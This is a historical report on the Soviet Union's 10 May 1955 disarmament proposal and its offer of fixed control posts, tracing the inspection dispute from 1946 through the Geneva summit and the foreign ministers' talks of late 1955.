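# The Soviet Disarmament Proposal of 10 May 1955 and Its Offer of Fixed Control Posts

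## The disarmament talks and the dispute over inspection before May 1955

On 10 May 1955, during private talks in London, the Soviet Union presented the United States, Britain, France and Canada with a plan to cut armies and abolish nuclear weapons. The plan accepted several Western terms that Moscow had resisted for years. It also offered fixed control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main motor highways and airfields. These would be permanent stations where international observers watched for preparations for a surprise attack. The Western delegates welcomed the plan, but their governments did not take it up, and the talks ended without agreement in September 1957.

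Much of what made the offer surprising, and much of what it left unresolved, stems from a dispute over inspection that began in 1946.

### The Subcommittee

The United Nations had been discussing disarmament since 1946 with almost no progress. According to Nogee's *The Diplomacy of Disarmament* (1960), serious negotiation largely stopped between mid-1948 and the spring of 1954. In November 1953 the General Assembly suggested that the main powers hold private talks. The Soviet Union abstained, which was encouraging because it had voted against every Assembly resolution on disarmament since 1946.

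On 19 April 1954 the UN Disarmament Commission set up a Subcommittee of five powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Canada was included because it had sat on the UN's earlier atomic energy commission, where it had a seat because its scientists and uranium had contributed to the wartime bomb. China had no seat, although every plan under discussion would have limited the Chinese army.

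The delegates met in private, in sessions that ran for weeks or months. As Clemens and Griffiths (1965) point out in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, the delegates expected the verbatim record to be published eventually, so they were also speaking to the public. The secrecy did not always hold. In March 1955 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, gave an interview about the talks to the Soviet news agency TASS. Anthony Nutting, his British counterpart, then gave the British version to the House of Commons, as recorded in Hansard (1955), the record of Parliament.

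### Inspectors first or prohibition first

By 1954 both sides said they wanted a total ban on nuclear weapons and much smaller armies, but they disagreed over the order of the steps. The West relied on the American nuclear stockpile and the Soviet Union on its large army, so each side preferred a timetable that reduced the other's advantage early. The New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1955), in *Soviet Arms Plan "Unacceptable"*, reported American officials as saying that the stockpile balanced the Soviet mass armies and that destroying it would give Moscow a vast military superiority.

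The first American answer to the problem was the Baruch Plan, presented by the financier Bernard Baruch in 1946. An international authority would have owned the world's uranium mines, refineries and reactors, and nobody else could have done atomic research. The Soviet Union replied by proposing a simple treaty that outlawed atomic weapons but included very little control. By 1954 hardly anyone was still pressing for the Baruch Plan, but it still affected how each side understood "control organ", the usual term for the international body that would supervise a disarmament agreement.

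The West wanted the control organ in place before disarmament began. Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, told the Commons in June 1954 that its officers had to be in position, with their equipment, when the cuts began. He also wanted a way of enforcing its decisions that the Soviet veto in the Security Council could not block (Hansard, 1954). That October he went further in the First Committee, where the General Assembly debates disarmament. He said inspectors should be free to visit any place at any time they thought fit, not only where they already had evidence of a breach, and should know what research was under way. In nuclear plants they would live on site and exercise something "akin to managerial control" (United Nations, 1954).

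To the Soviet government, this looked like the Baruch Plan introduced in stages. Andrei Vyshinsky, who led the Soviet delegation, replied on 25 October 1954, and the United Nations record of his speech is probably the best short statement of the Soviet case. He argued that since 1948 the West had wanted to set up the control organ before trying to agree on a ban on the bomb. "But suppose we do not reach agreement?" he asked. In that case, he argued, inspectors would be working in Soviet factories while the United States still had its bombs.

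Vyshinsky also objected that the Baruch version of such a body would have been a "super-State" that gave orders to national economies and could, by majority vote, turn an alleged violation into a pretext for war. As an example he cited William Bullitt, a former American ambassador to Moscow, who he said had called a Soviet plan to raise steel output to 60 million tons a year proof of aggression. In 1949 the Soviet Union also rejected a French proposal to collect, check and publish figures on everyone's armed forces, calling it a way of gathering secret intelligence.

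The Soviet objections had some basis, because the Soviet Union hid its airfields and factories and so had more to lose from inspection than a country that printed them on maps. But the Soviet alternative had a major flaw, since a government could have scrapped its bombs before anyone was entitled to check whether its rival had done the same. During the 1954 talks, Moscow wanted the ban to take effect together with the "establishment" of a control organ, and Lloyd reported that the Soviet delegate used "establishment" to mean the start of negotiations about the organ's powers.

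### The Anglo-French plan

Britain and France tried to get round this on 11 June 1954 with a memorandum that tied the conventional cuts and the nuclear ban together in phases:

- In the opening phase the control organ would be set up and put in position. Armed forces would stay frozen at their level of 31 December 1953.
- In the middle phase states would make half of the agreed cuts in conventional forces, and the manufacture of nuclear weapons would stop.
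- In the closing phase states would make the other half of the cuts, and then eliminate their nuclear weapons altogether.

The control organ would decide when to move from one phase to the next. States would meanwhile promise not to use nuclear weapons except in defence against aggression.

For the West this was a real attempt at a bargain, since it gave the nuclear ban a definite place, though no date, in the sequence of a single treaty. But the inspectors still came first and the abolition of the bomb last. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss the plan, saying that talking about details was a waste of time until the others had accepted an immediate, unsupervised ban on using nuclear weapons. The session closed on 22 June, after 19 meetings, with nothing agreed.

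### Three changes of position in six months

The Soviet position changed on 30 September 1954, when Vyshinsky told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union would negotiate a treaty "on the basis of" the Anglo-French plan. The Soviet draft resolution, printed in the United Nations record of the speech, had two stages of six months or a year each. In the first, states would make half the conventional cuts under a temporary commission with the right to demand information from governments. In the second, they would make the remaining cuts and abolish nuclear weapons, and a permanent organ would be created with power to inspect "on a continuing basis".

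Lloyd credited Vyshinsky with dropping the demand that an unsupervised ban come first, and with letting half the conventional cuts precede nuclear disarmament. But he thought the final stage repeated the old Soviet plan, since the cuts, the ban and control would all take effect together. He therefore asked for a yes or no answer on whether governments must agree on the control organ's powers before they started to disarm, and on whether its officials must be in place and ready to work before then.

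Vyshinsky came close to answering yes to the first question, saying that the organ's powers belonged in the treaty, which states would sign before disarming. On the second question, he said that the treaty would settle the matter, but his own draft did not mention it, and he confirmed that there would be no on-site supervision during the opening stage. He also made an offer that is often overlooked. The Soviet Union would accept the permanent organ from the first day if the nuclear ban also began that day. Moscow was apparently willing to accept inspectors, but not before the ban took effect.

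The mood was good enough that on 4 November the Assembly voted unanimously for more talks along these lines. Nogee counts the vote as the great powers' first unanimous decision on a disarmament resolution since 1946.

Some people doubted the Soviet motive even then. After the plan for a joint European army failed in 1954, the Western powers had agreed in London to arm West Germany within their alliance, and Soviet diplomacy had preventing this as a main aim. Much of Vyshinsky's September speech was about German militarism. The Dutch delegate noted that, according to the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda*, disarmament could succeed only if the London agreements were rejected. He concluded that the disarmament campaign served the campaign against those agreements.

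On 18 February 1955, a week before the Subcommittee was due to meet again, TASS carried a Soviet government statement that returned to a position similar to the earlier one. It called on states to destroy all their nuclear stocks at once and freeze their forces at the level of 1 January 1955. American officials noticed immediately that a freeze at that date would also have ruled out a West German army. Oddly, the proposal did not ban the production of new nuclear weapons. The Western delegates said they could accept the destruction of stocks as part of a full programme with inspection and a production ban. Gromyko refused, insisting that the stocks be destroyed before anyone examined the rest of the programme. This dispute took up most of the first three weeks of the session.

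The retreat came while Stalin's successors were still settling who was in charge after his death in March 1953. Georgy Malenkov, the premier whom Vyshinsky had quoted in September, lost the post to Nikolai Bulganin ten days before the TASS statement, and the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was gaining power. Nobody has shown that the change of premier was connected to the retreat, and Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, warn that nearly all evidence about Soviet motives in these years is circumstantial.

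The hard line lasted about three weeks, whatever its cause. On 11 March the Soviet Union again seemed willing to work from the Anglo-French plan, and on 18 March it submitted a new draft.

### Where the two sides stood in March and April 1955

The 18 March draft had much in common with the plan the Western delegations had introduced ten days earlier. Both began with a freeze on forces and military spending, and both made the conventional cuts in two stages. They differed very little on when to stop producing nuclear weapons, since the West wanted this at the end of the first stage and the Soviet Union at the beginning of the second. Clemens and Griffiths think the common ground was possibly wider than at any time since 1945. They also list the remaining differences, and the table below follows their comparison.

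| Issue | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Force levels (ceilings on the size of each state's armed forces) | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | A cut of one third for all five |
| Timing of the nuclear ban | After all the conventional cuts (in the British and French offer of 19 April, after three quarters of them) | At the start of the second stage of conventional cuts |
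| Control organ | One body, whose powers grow as the programme moves from conventional to nuclear weapons | A temporary body for conventional cuts, then a permanent one for nuclear weapons |
| Passage between stages | When the control organ reports that it can go ahead, with inspectors in place beforehand; deadlines only tentative | On a fixed calendar of 6 to 12 months a stage, with inspectors arriving as each stage begins |
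| Inspectors' access | Any installation the inspectors need to see to do their work | Only establishments subject to control, and only within the inspectors' supervisory functions |

The dispute over force levels was partly about the size of the Soviet army, which the Soviet Union did not publish. Cutting every army by one third would leave the largest still the largest, and without the Soviet figure outsiders could not calculate how many Soviet troops would remain. When the Western delegates asked how large Soviet forces would be after the cut, Gromyko said that Moscow would tell them once the treaty was signed.

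The two sides disagreed about how to move from one stage of disarmament to the next. Soviet writers saw leftovers of the Baruch Plan in the Western scheme, and Western writers complained of total automatism in the Soviet one. Both criticisms had merit, because a control organ that decides when to move on could delay the nuclear stage indefinitely, while a fixed calendar would continue on schedule even if a state was cheating.

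The last row mattered most, and it is easy to miss because both texts promised inspectors "unrestricted access". In the Western version, inspectors would decide as they went along what they needed access to. In the Soviet version, they could enter only the "objects of control", the sites specified in the agreement. They could then confirm what a government had declared, but would have a hard time finding anything it had not declared.

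Even the inspection the West proposed might not have been enough to control nuclear weapons. The United States had tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953, and both had been stockpiling nuclear material for years. Western officials had begun to talk of a "point of no return", after which there would be so much material that inspectors could not account for all of it, and the margin of error alone would be large enough to hide an arsenal. Nogee puts that point in the early 1950s and notes that Soviet public statements hardly mentioned the problem.

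President Eisenhower had come to the same view in private. On 10 February 1955 he told his National Security Council that he would accept the abolition of nuclear weapons "right this minute", even with no cut in conventional forces, if someone could show him a foolproof system, but that he no longer believed one was possible. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) also records Henry Cabot Lodge's prediction that the London session, where he was about to represent the United States, would be largely "a cold war exercise". The Council decided to keep the existing American positions while a new presidential adviser reviewed the whole policy, and to say nothing that might tie its hands later. The American delegation therefore went to London to defend a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons under inspection.

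Britain and France continued to seek a compromise. On 19 April they proposed that the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons should begin once states had made 75 per cent of the conventional cuts, midway between the 50 per cent in the Soviet draft and the 100 per cent in the Western plan. Their proposal depended on deep cuts in the forces of the five great powers and an effective system of control. The United States and Canada withheld their approval until they saw how the Soviet Union responded, a detail that Soviet historians later emphasized.

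Nutting told the Commons in June (Hansard (1955)) that the Soviet representative had maintained for several weeks that the compromise did not advance the work at all and met none of Moscow's objections to the timing or to the powers of the control organ. On 10 May the Soviet representative announced that he had a new proposal.

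## What the Soviet Union offered on 10 May 1955

The Soviet representative, Yakov Malik, who was ambassador in London, made a proposal that went well beyond the March draft. It appears in the annexes to the UN's *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (1955). The proposal's title covers cutting armaments, banning atomic weapons and "the elimination of the threat of a new war". Its three parts are a political declaration about the cold war, a two-stage disarmament programme, and a section on international control.

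Moscow published the text the same evening, only a few hours after the delegates received it in their private sessions. A twelve-page pamphlet printed in New York, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), reproduced it in full and advertised "strict international control and inspection" on the cover. The wording was odd, since the Soviet drafters had devoted much of the third part to explaining why strict inspection could not yet work.

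### The political declaration

In the declaration, the Soviet Union listed the main quarrels of the cold war and asked governments to settle them soon. It called for an end to war propaganda, the withdrawal of occupation troops from Germany, the closure of military bases on foreign soil and the settlement of disputes in the Far East. The stated purpose, quoted by Clemens and Griffiths, was to "create the requisite conditions for the execution of a broad disarmament program".

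That phrase can be read in two ways. It could make the settlements a condition, so that disarmament had to wait until the great powers agreed about Germany, which they had failed to do for ten years, or it could be only a preamble, so that the rest of the proposal could go ahead without them. The second reading has some support, because the programme that followed was scheduled by calendar dates rather than by diplomatic progress. But at least one Western government took the first reading seriously. In the Disarmament Commission's records for 1956 (UN, 1956), a Western delegate says the Soviet government had made political settlements "a necessary condition" on 10 May 1955, and that Gromyko's answers showed it had since dropped the idea.

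Germany was the sensitive case because West Germany had joined NATO only days before the proposal. In the Commons on 13 June, the Labour MP Reginald Paget asked whether the Soviet terms depended on Germany making no contribution to Western defence. Nutting replied that the terms did not mention a German contribution, and that the document's political questions lay outside the Subcommittee's remit and would go to the coming four-power talks (Hansard). He was right about the disarmament terms, but a withdrawal of foreign troops from Germany would have changed what NATO could do there.

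### Force levels and the timetable

Under the programme, the five great powers would first freeze their forces and military spending at 1954 levels, using the base year the West wanted. Moscow had earlier proposed 1 January 1955, so the change made little difference to troop levels. It mattered more for budgets because it determined which year's spending would set the limit.

The United States, the Soviet Union and China would then each cut their forces to a fixed ceiling of between 1 million and 1.5 million, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. They would limit their conventional weapons and military budgets "accordingly", as Nutting told the Commons. The West had proposed these ceilings, and Moscow had resisted them for weeks, preferring a one-third cut for all.

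Suppose one country has 4 million men under arms and another has 3 million. Cutting both armies by one third leaves about 2.7 million and 2 million, so the first is still larger by the same proportion. A common ceiling of 1.5 million makes them equal, and the first country has to release 2.5 million men while the second releases 1.5 million. The Soviet Union was accepting a rule that made the larger army give up a larger share of its men. American negotiators still relied on this in 1957, when they refused to let the Soviet Union keep larger forces than the United States. They pointed out, in a document published by the US State Department, that Moscow had been negotiating on the basis of equality since 10 May 1955.

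Even with the ceilings accepted, the range for the three largest powers left half a million men per country to bargain over, and the Soviet Union still had not said how large its army was.

Each stage was to last one year, the first in 1956 and the second in 1957, with half of the cuts in each. Governments would have had less than eight months to draft, sign and ratify a treaty before the first stage began, and the world's largest armies would have had only two years to shrink to their new size. The calendar was fixed, as it had been in the March draft, so the dispute over who should decide when to move to the next stage continued.

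### The nuclear terms

The nuclear measures came in four steps, spread over both stages:

- At the start of the first round of cuts, states would pledge not to use nuclear weapons.
- At the start of the second stage, they would stop making them.
- Once states had made three quarters of the conventional cuts, the complete prohibition would take effect.
- States would then destroy their stocks while making the last quarter of the cuts, and turn the nuclear material over to peaceful uses.

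The three-quarters rule was the Anglo-French compromise of 19 April. In the invented example above, the country with 4 million men would have about 2.1 million left when the prohibition took effect, with a little over 600,000 still to release. Soviet drafts since September 1954 had placed the abolition of nuclear weapons after half the conventional cuts, so under the new rule the Soviet army would have to shrink a good deal further before the United States gave up its bombs. The West placed some value on this link between the two kinds of disarmament. The delegate who spoke in 1956 listed the Soviet Union's later withdrawal of it as a retreat and clearly regretted it.

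If states had made the cuts at an even pace, they would have reached the three-quarters point in the middle of 1957. That would have left the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain about six months to destroy all their nuclear weapons.

The pledge in the first step would have caused serious trouble for NATO. The Anglo-French plan had allowed states to use nuclear weapons in defence against aggression, and let them judge when that applied. The Soviet version kept the exception but gave the decision to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A NATO government under Soviet attack would have needed Soviet consent, or at least a Soviet abstention, before it could lawfully use a nuclear weapon. Most of the Soviet army would still have been in place in 1956.

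Nutting also noticed that a passage on the peaceful use of nuclear energy followed a paper the Western delegations had tabled that spring. The point had not been in dispute, but the similarity was another sign that the Soviet side had read the Western papers closely.

### Tests, bases and the world conference

Other parts of the programme had no Western model. As one of the first measures, the nuclear powers would stop testing atomic and hydrogen weapons. India had called for a halt in 1954, but Clemens and Griffiths note that no great power had proposed a test ban before. An international commission would supervise the ban and report to the General Assembly. The clause did not specify how the commission would detect tests, or whether it would have its own stations or instruments.

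A test ban required much less inspection than a production ban, because a government can make a bomb unseen inside a factory, but a large explosion in the atmosphere spreads fallout that other countries can collect. Clemens and Griffiths see the test ban and the fixed control posts as the beginning of Soviet interest in partial measures, meaning limited steps that governments can agree without a complete treaty. In May 1955, though, Moscow offered both only as part of the first stage of a package that also included the troop cuts, the pledge on nuclear weapons and the closure of bases.

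The most lopsided term in the package would have required states to close all their military bases on other countries' territory during 1956 and 1957. The Soviet Union had a few such bases, but American bombers depended on airfields in Britain, North Africa and elsewhere to reach Soviet targets. If both countries gave up their foreign bases, Soviet forces would still be close to Western Europe, while American forces would be across an ocean.

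The proposal gave no troop figures for smaller countries. A world disarmament conference, to meet early in 1956, would set their ceilings and deal with many other details. The first stage would have begun by then, so the great powers would have started making cuts before they knew what limits, if any, would apply to their neighbours and allies. The conference would presumably also have set the size of the new West German army, which is the closest the programme came to addressing the issue Paget had raised.

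Finally, the control organ would refer violations to the Security Council, which alone could decide how to prevent or punish them. Lloyd had asked in 1954 for a way round the Soviet veto, and the Soviet Union was now plainly refusing. Any of the five permanent members could have blocked action against itself. China's seat still belonged to the Communist government's main enemy, the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which would therefore have had a veto. The Communist government would have had no vote on violations, even though the treaty would cap its army.

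### The argument about hidden weapons

The section on control opens its argument with a premise about trust: many states feared for their security and could not reasonably be expected to let foreigners into the factories and other facilities on which it depended. Vyshinsky had said much the same in October 1954.

The second premise was new for a Soviet government. A country with a civilian nuclear industry accumulates material that it can also use in bombs, and making them in secret is then quite feasible. A treaty with inspectors would not change this, because "there are possibilities beyond the reach of international control for evading this control". A government could sign, admit the inspectors and still build a hidden arsenal for a surprise attack. The Soviet government concluded that an agreement claiming to prevent this would "create a false sense of security".

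Eisenhower and other Western officials had already come to much the same view, but now the Soviet Union had put it in an official proposal. Clemens and Griffiths think this effectively ended the Soviet demand for a simple ban without inspection. The Soviet government had warned the world about secret bomb factories, so it could not easily go back to asking its rivals to scrap their bombs on trust.

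The day after Malik spoke, Bulganin defended the section in Warsaw, at the conference that founded the Warsaw Pact. "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control," he said.

Yet the same document called for the complete abolition of nuclear weapons by the end of 1957. Clemens and Griffiths rightly describe this as an inner contradiction. If inspectors could not find hidden bombs, a government that destroyed its own stock in 1957 could not know whether its rival had done the same. The Soviet drafters proposed to resolve this by first reducing tension, using political settlements and protection against surprise attack to build trust. Clemens and Griffiths read this as implying that states would then either accept unrestricted inspection or no longer feel a need for it, though they note that Moscow never said it would accept such inspection.

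This answer addresses only one of two obstacles that the drafters had treated as one. The political obstacle was that governments would not open their factories, which better relations might well change. The technical obstacle was that, even with the factories open, nobody could account for all the nuclear material that states had already produced. If inspectors can trace 95 per cent of the material from a programme big enough for a thousand bombs, enough for fifty is still missing. Good relations might make people worry less about the missing material, but would not help anyone find it.

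### Posts in the first stage, access in the second

The proposal then described war preparations that inspectors could perhaps detect. It argued that even in the nuclear age, a country preparing a major war has to gather troops, tanks, aircraft and ships and move them through a limited number of transport centres. Several divisions passing through a railway junction would be far harder to hide than a bomb in a building. This report later considers whether that was still true of an attack by bombers.

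In the first stage, the control organ would set up posts "at large ports, at railway junctions, on main motor highways, and in aerodromes" on the territory of every state concerned, on a reciprocal basis. The observers would watch for dangerous concentrations of land, air or naval forces. The proposal did not give them a right to travel or to visit factories, which made it much easier for a secretive government to accept. The Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its main stations and harbours, which thousands of its citizens saw every day, but not its secret plants.

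The proposal was still a real change in the Soviet position. In the autumn of 1954, Vyshinsky had confirmed that nobody would supervise the first stage on site. The new proposal replaced the temporary and permanent bodies of the March draft with a single control organ that would exist from the start, and its staff would live at Soviet transport centres during the first cuts.

Those observers were meant to warn of an attack, not to check the cuts. To find out whether a government was dismissing half of the agreed number of soldiers in 1956, the control organ would have had to rely on information it could demand from governments about their reductions and on the records of their military budgets, including the decisions of parliaments and ministries. Budget records would have been some use, since it is difficult to feed and pay a million men without leaving a trace in the accounts. But the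 inspected government wrote those records itself, and no inspector would have been entitled to enter a barracks and count the soldiers.

The control organ would gain stronger powers in the second stage. It would keep internationally recruited inspectors in every signatory country. They could inspect continuously and would have access at all times to the "objects of control", within the limits of their supervisory functions. This was close to the wording of the March draft, and it still gave inspectors no right to look at undeclared sites, where the drafters themselves said the danger lay.

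The order of the two stages fits the argument about trust, because a government that fears spying can give up a little secrecy first, see how its rival uses the access, and give up more a year later. To the West, the same order looked risky. By January 1957, when inspectors would first gain access to the objects of control, every great power was supposed to have made half its cuts and closed some of its bases. If inspectors were then obstructed, the nuclear prohibition would still take effect about six months later under the fixed calendar.

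### What the text left open

For a scheme that was supposed to warn of war, the clause on control posts was very short. A government thinking of accepting it would have wanted to know at least the following:

- How many posts there would be, and who would choose the sites. "Large ports" and "main motor highways" could mean a dozen places in the Soviet Union or several hundred.
- Who would serve in them. The control organ would run the posts, but the clause did not mention the observers' nationality, or whether the host government could refuse individuals or supply some of the staff.
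- What the observers could do on the spot. Seeing a sealed freight train pass is very different from being allowed to open it, and the same goes for a closed hangar.
- How they would report. A warning of surprise attack is worthless if it has to travel over the attacker's telephone lines, or wait for a committee to approve it.
- What counted as a dangerous concentration. Armies hold manoeuvres every year, and on some days these look a lot like preparations for war.

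The second stage had similar gaps, and they were substantial. The proposal did not list the objects of control or explain how to add to them, and it did not meet the Western demand that inspectors be in position before each stage began. When the Subcommittee met again after the summer, France submitted papers on the control body's structure, its powers and the objects it should control, and Britain submitted another on the control organ, as the UN list of annexes shows.

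Nutting welcomed the proposal but told the Commons that it was not clear whether the control organ, which he called "the nub of the whole question", would have adequate powers to guarantee that every state carried out the cuts. The complaint persisted in December. According to the UN (1955) record of a First Committee meeting on the 7th, one delegate had praised the Soviet proposals for adopting many Western views but objected that they did not provide the means to guarantee disarmament. He had repeatedly asked the Soviet Union to agree to a control organ with adequate powers and had received no reply.

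The CIA was blunter. In an assessment apparently written before the London session closed, its analysts noted that some of the new features came from British and French plans, and concluded that the concessions left Moscow's "basic opposition" to effective international control unchanged. This goes a bit too far, because a government simply opposed to control would not have offered to station foreign observers at its airfields in the first year. But the analysts were correct that the Soviet position had not changed on the right the West cared about most, which was to search for what a government had not declared.

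### The terms compared with the Western position

| Term | What the Soviet Union proposed | Standing on 10 May 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on forces and spending | At the 1954 level | Accepted from the West |
| Force levels | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | Accepted from the West |
| Nuclear prohibition | After three quarters of the conventional cuts | Accepted from Britain and France |
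| Peaceful use of nuclear energy | A passage that followed the Western paper | Accepted from the West |
| Control organ | One body throughout, with growing powers | Accepted in principle; its powers still disputed |
| Hidden nuclear production | Admitted to be beyond the reach of inspection | New in a Soviet proposal; Western officials already believed it |
| Fixed control posts | At ports, railway junctions, highways and airfields in the first stage | New |
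| Nuclear tests | Ended in the first stage, under an international commission | New from a great power |
| Use of nuclear weapons before the prohibition | Only in defence against aggression, and only if the Security Council agreed | Disputed |
| Foreign bases | All closed in 1956 and 1957 | Disputed |
| Other countries' forces | Left to a world conference early in 1956 | Disputed |
| Passage between stages | Automatic, after one year | Disputed |
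| Arrival of inspectors | As each stage began; the West wanted them in position beforehand | Disputed |
| Inspectors' access | Objects of control only, from the second stage | Disputed |
| Violations | Referred to the Security Council, subject to the veto | Disputed |
| Political settlements | Called for in the declaration, possibly as a condition | Disputed |

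## What became of the offer, May 1955 to September 1957

### A warm welcome and an early adjournment

The first Western response came the same day, when Jules Moch, the French delegate, called the Soviet move "historic" because it repeated earlier Western proposals. He added that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". On 12 May James Wadsworth of the United States said he was "gratified" that Moscow had accepted so much of what the West had been proposing. The Canadian delegate spoke of "a marked advance" and Nutting of "a significant advance". Clemens and Griffiths, who quote all four, think the remarks show how much agreement there suddenly seemed to be, at least in words.

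The Subcommittee stopped work on 18 May. On the day Malik presented his plan, the Western powers had invited the Soviet leaders to a summit conference, and their delegates now proposed to adjourn until the leaders had met. Clemens and Griffiths suppose that the delegates expected the summit to change the terms of the discussion. The Soviet delegation, outnumbered four to one, protested that the Subcommittee should continue so that the leaders would have the basis of an agreement in front of them.

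The Western argument was reasonable up to a point, since delegates can't bargain very usefully when their superiors are about to meet. But the clause on control posts had left most of the practical questions open, and the delegates, who had just spent ten weeks on the subject, were the obvious people to raise them. Because of the adjournment, they lost two months in which they could have done so.

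On 6 July 1955 the Labour MP William Warbey asked for the British government's policy on the proposal, and Nutting replied that the Western governments were examining it in detail. Warbey then raised a press suggestion that ministers had stopped believing in nuclear disarmament just as it became a real prospect. Nutting said he had seen nothing to suggest that, and that British policy was still to work for a comprehensive agreement under international supervision (Hansard, 1955).

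### The Geneva summit

Eisenhower, Bulganin, the British prime minister Anthony Eden and the French premier Edgar Faure met in Geneva on 18 July and turned to disarmament on the afternoon of the 21st. Bulganin chaired the session. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, he opened by saying that the three Western governments had not yet given their views on the 10 May proposal and that he would like to hear them.

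He then submitted a revised version that kept the control posts, the force levels and the staged abolition of nuclear weapons. Clemens and Griffiths note that it left out the political declaration, the passage about hidden weapons, the two-year timetable and the closure of foreign bases, which removed several of the terms the West found hardest to accept. Bulganin also suggested that the four powers immediately promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

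But he added a new obstacle, a ceiling of 150,000 to 200,000 men on the army of each smaller country. In May the Soviet Union had left the size of those armies to a world conference. West Germany was planning an army of 500,000, and Clemens and Griffiths have no doubt that the ceiling was aimed at it.

Eisenhower spoke next and hardly mentioned force levels. He said that American experts had found no inspection method that could make certain nuclear weapons were eliminated, and no way to check what a government really spent on arms. He thought many past plans were "more sweeping than can be insured by effective inspection". He therefore proposed a much narrower plan, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and let each other photograph their whole territory from the air. Like the control posts, the plan, which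 became known as Open Skies, was meant to guard against a surprise attack, but it did not require anyone to disarm.

The other two leaders also made proposals. Eden proposed that teams appointed by the military commanders on both sides jointly inspect the forces facing each other across the East-West line in Europe. Faure wanted governments to publish their forces and budgets, and to pay the savings from disarmament into peaceful projects. He saw the payments as an automatic penalty for cheating, because a government that secretly kept its army would still owe the money.

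Clemens and Griffiths write that there was no real negotiation on disarmament at Geneva, and that the Western leaders ignored Bulganin's plan except to assert that static posts could not guard against surprise attack. This is slightly unfair to Eden, who welcomed the 10 May proposals, said they had brought the two sides closer, and hoped the Subcommittee would take them up soon. But they are right on the main point, because Bulganin had asked for an answer to a disarmament plan and by the end of the afternoon had instead received three Western schemes for inspection and publicity.

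Eisenhower and Khrushchev discussed the two sides' plans afterwards, at the buffet. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records only Eisenhower's account, which he gave his advisers a week later. Bulganin had just promised to study Open Skies. According to Eisenhower, Khrushchev came up to him, said he disagreed with Bulganin, and called Open Skies impractical and mainly propaganda. He asked Eisenhower to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May instead. Eisenhower answered that he would take the Soviet plan if the Soviets would take his. Khrushchev did not reply, and "ran out".

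Khrushchev objected that aerial photography had nothing to do with reducing arms. Eisenhower said that posts at ports and airports would need too many inspectors, and Khrushchev replied that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of a country's forces.

The conversation set the terms of the argument for most of the next two years. Both governments could truthfully say they favoured fixed control posts, but each attached a condition. The United States would accept the posts if the Soviet Union accepted the flights, and the Soviet Union would put the posts into effect if the West agreed to cut its forces.

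### The reservation

The Subcommittee met again in New York on 29 August. The American delegate was now Harold Stassen, the presidential adviser reviewing disarmament policy. On 6 September he announced a "reservation" on all the disarmament positions the United States had taken before the Geneva summit.

Until it finished its review, Washington no longer stood by the force levels of 1 to 1.5 million or its programme for abolishing nuclear weapons. Moscow had accepted those force levels four months earlier, in May. Stassen and the other Western delegates continued to promote the Geneva inspection schemes and called for more research into the difficulties of control that the Soviet Union had described on 10 May.

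The reservation was partly defensible. It suspended the old positions without repudiating them, and a government still rewriting its policy can't honestly bargain over the previous version. The Soviet passage on hidden weapons had also weakened the case for any plan, Western or Soviet, that promised to abolish the bomb. But the review lasted until the middle of November 1956, so for fourteen months the United States, the most powerful member of the Subcommittee, had no agreed position on final force levels. Clemens and Griffiths quote Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations, who judged that the exchanges of this period could only be "debates, even among our allies, and not true negotiations". Some American officials also disliked the reservation. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations*, Lodge told Stassen that he should have authority to lift it.

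The session closed on 7 October with no agreement. That day the United States offered to extend aerial inspection to other countries, so that Soviet aircraft could also photograph American bases overseas.

### Posts with flights, or posts with cuts

Bulganin had meanwhile set out his objections to Open Skies in a letter of 19 September. Eisenhower replied briefly on 11 October from Denver, where he was recovering from a heart attack. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, he wrote that he had not forgotten the Soviet idea of inspection teams at key points, and that if Bulganin felt it would help to create a better spirit, "we could accept that too".

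With this phrase, President Eisenhower publicly accepted the posts, five months after Malik proposed them. The last word limited his acceptance, because he was offering to take the posts in addition to Open Skies. The offer was still worth exploring, because a system with observers on the ground and cameras overhead would have been more than either side had proposed alone, and it would have let the Soviet Union inspect the United States in the same way.

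The foreign ministers took up the question at Geneva in November. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, called a combined system a decisive first step and said it could mark the end of the arms race. Antoine Pinay of France and Harold Macmillan of Britain also wanted to merge the two plans. Macmillan then used the Soviet Union's argument about hidden weapons to attack the whole idea of comprehensive disarmament.

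The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, would not merge the plans. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings* lists his complaints about Open Skies:

- It would be enormously expensive.
- It did not cover American bases abroad or America's allies.
- It would hand each side information that it could use to plan an attack.
- It could not guarantee warning, because it had no control posts on the ground.

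The fourth complaint was odd, since the West was offering at that meeting to add the posts. The American offer of 7 October had also partly met the second complaint. Molotov made one concession, saying that the Soviet Union would look favourably on aerial inspection in the "concluding stage" of a disarmament agreement. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles told Eisenhower that this "was something", because Moscow had never before accepted aerial inspection on any terms.

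Five days later Dulles called on Molotov to see whether they could at least agree on a joint text. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Molotov's Suite, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) records Molotov's objection that the Western draft mentioned the Soviet plan only as a plan for control points, which were "merely a part of a comprehensive plan". He wanted the text to name the proposals of 10 May and 21 July. Dulles did not want them first on the list, because that would mean starting with the prohibition of atomic weapons.

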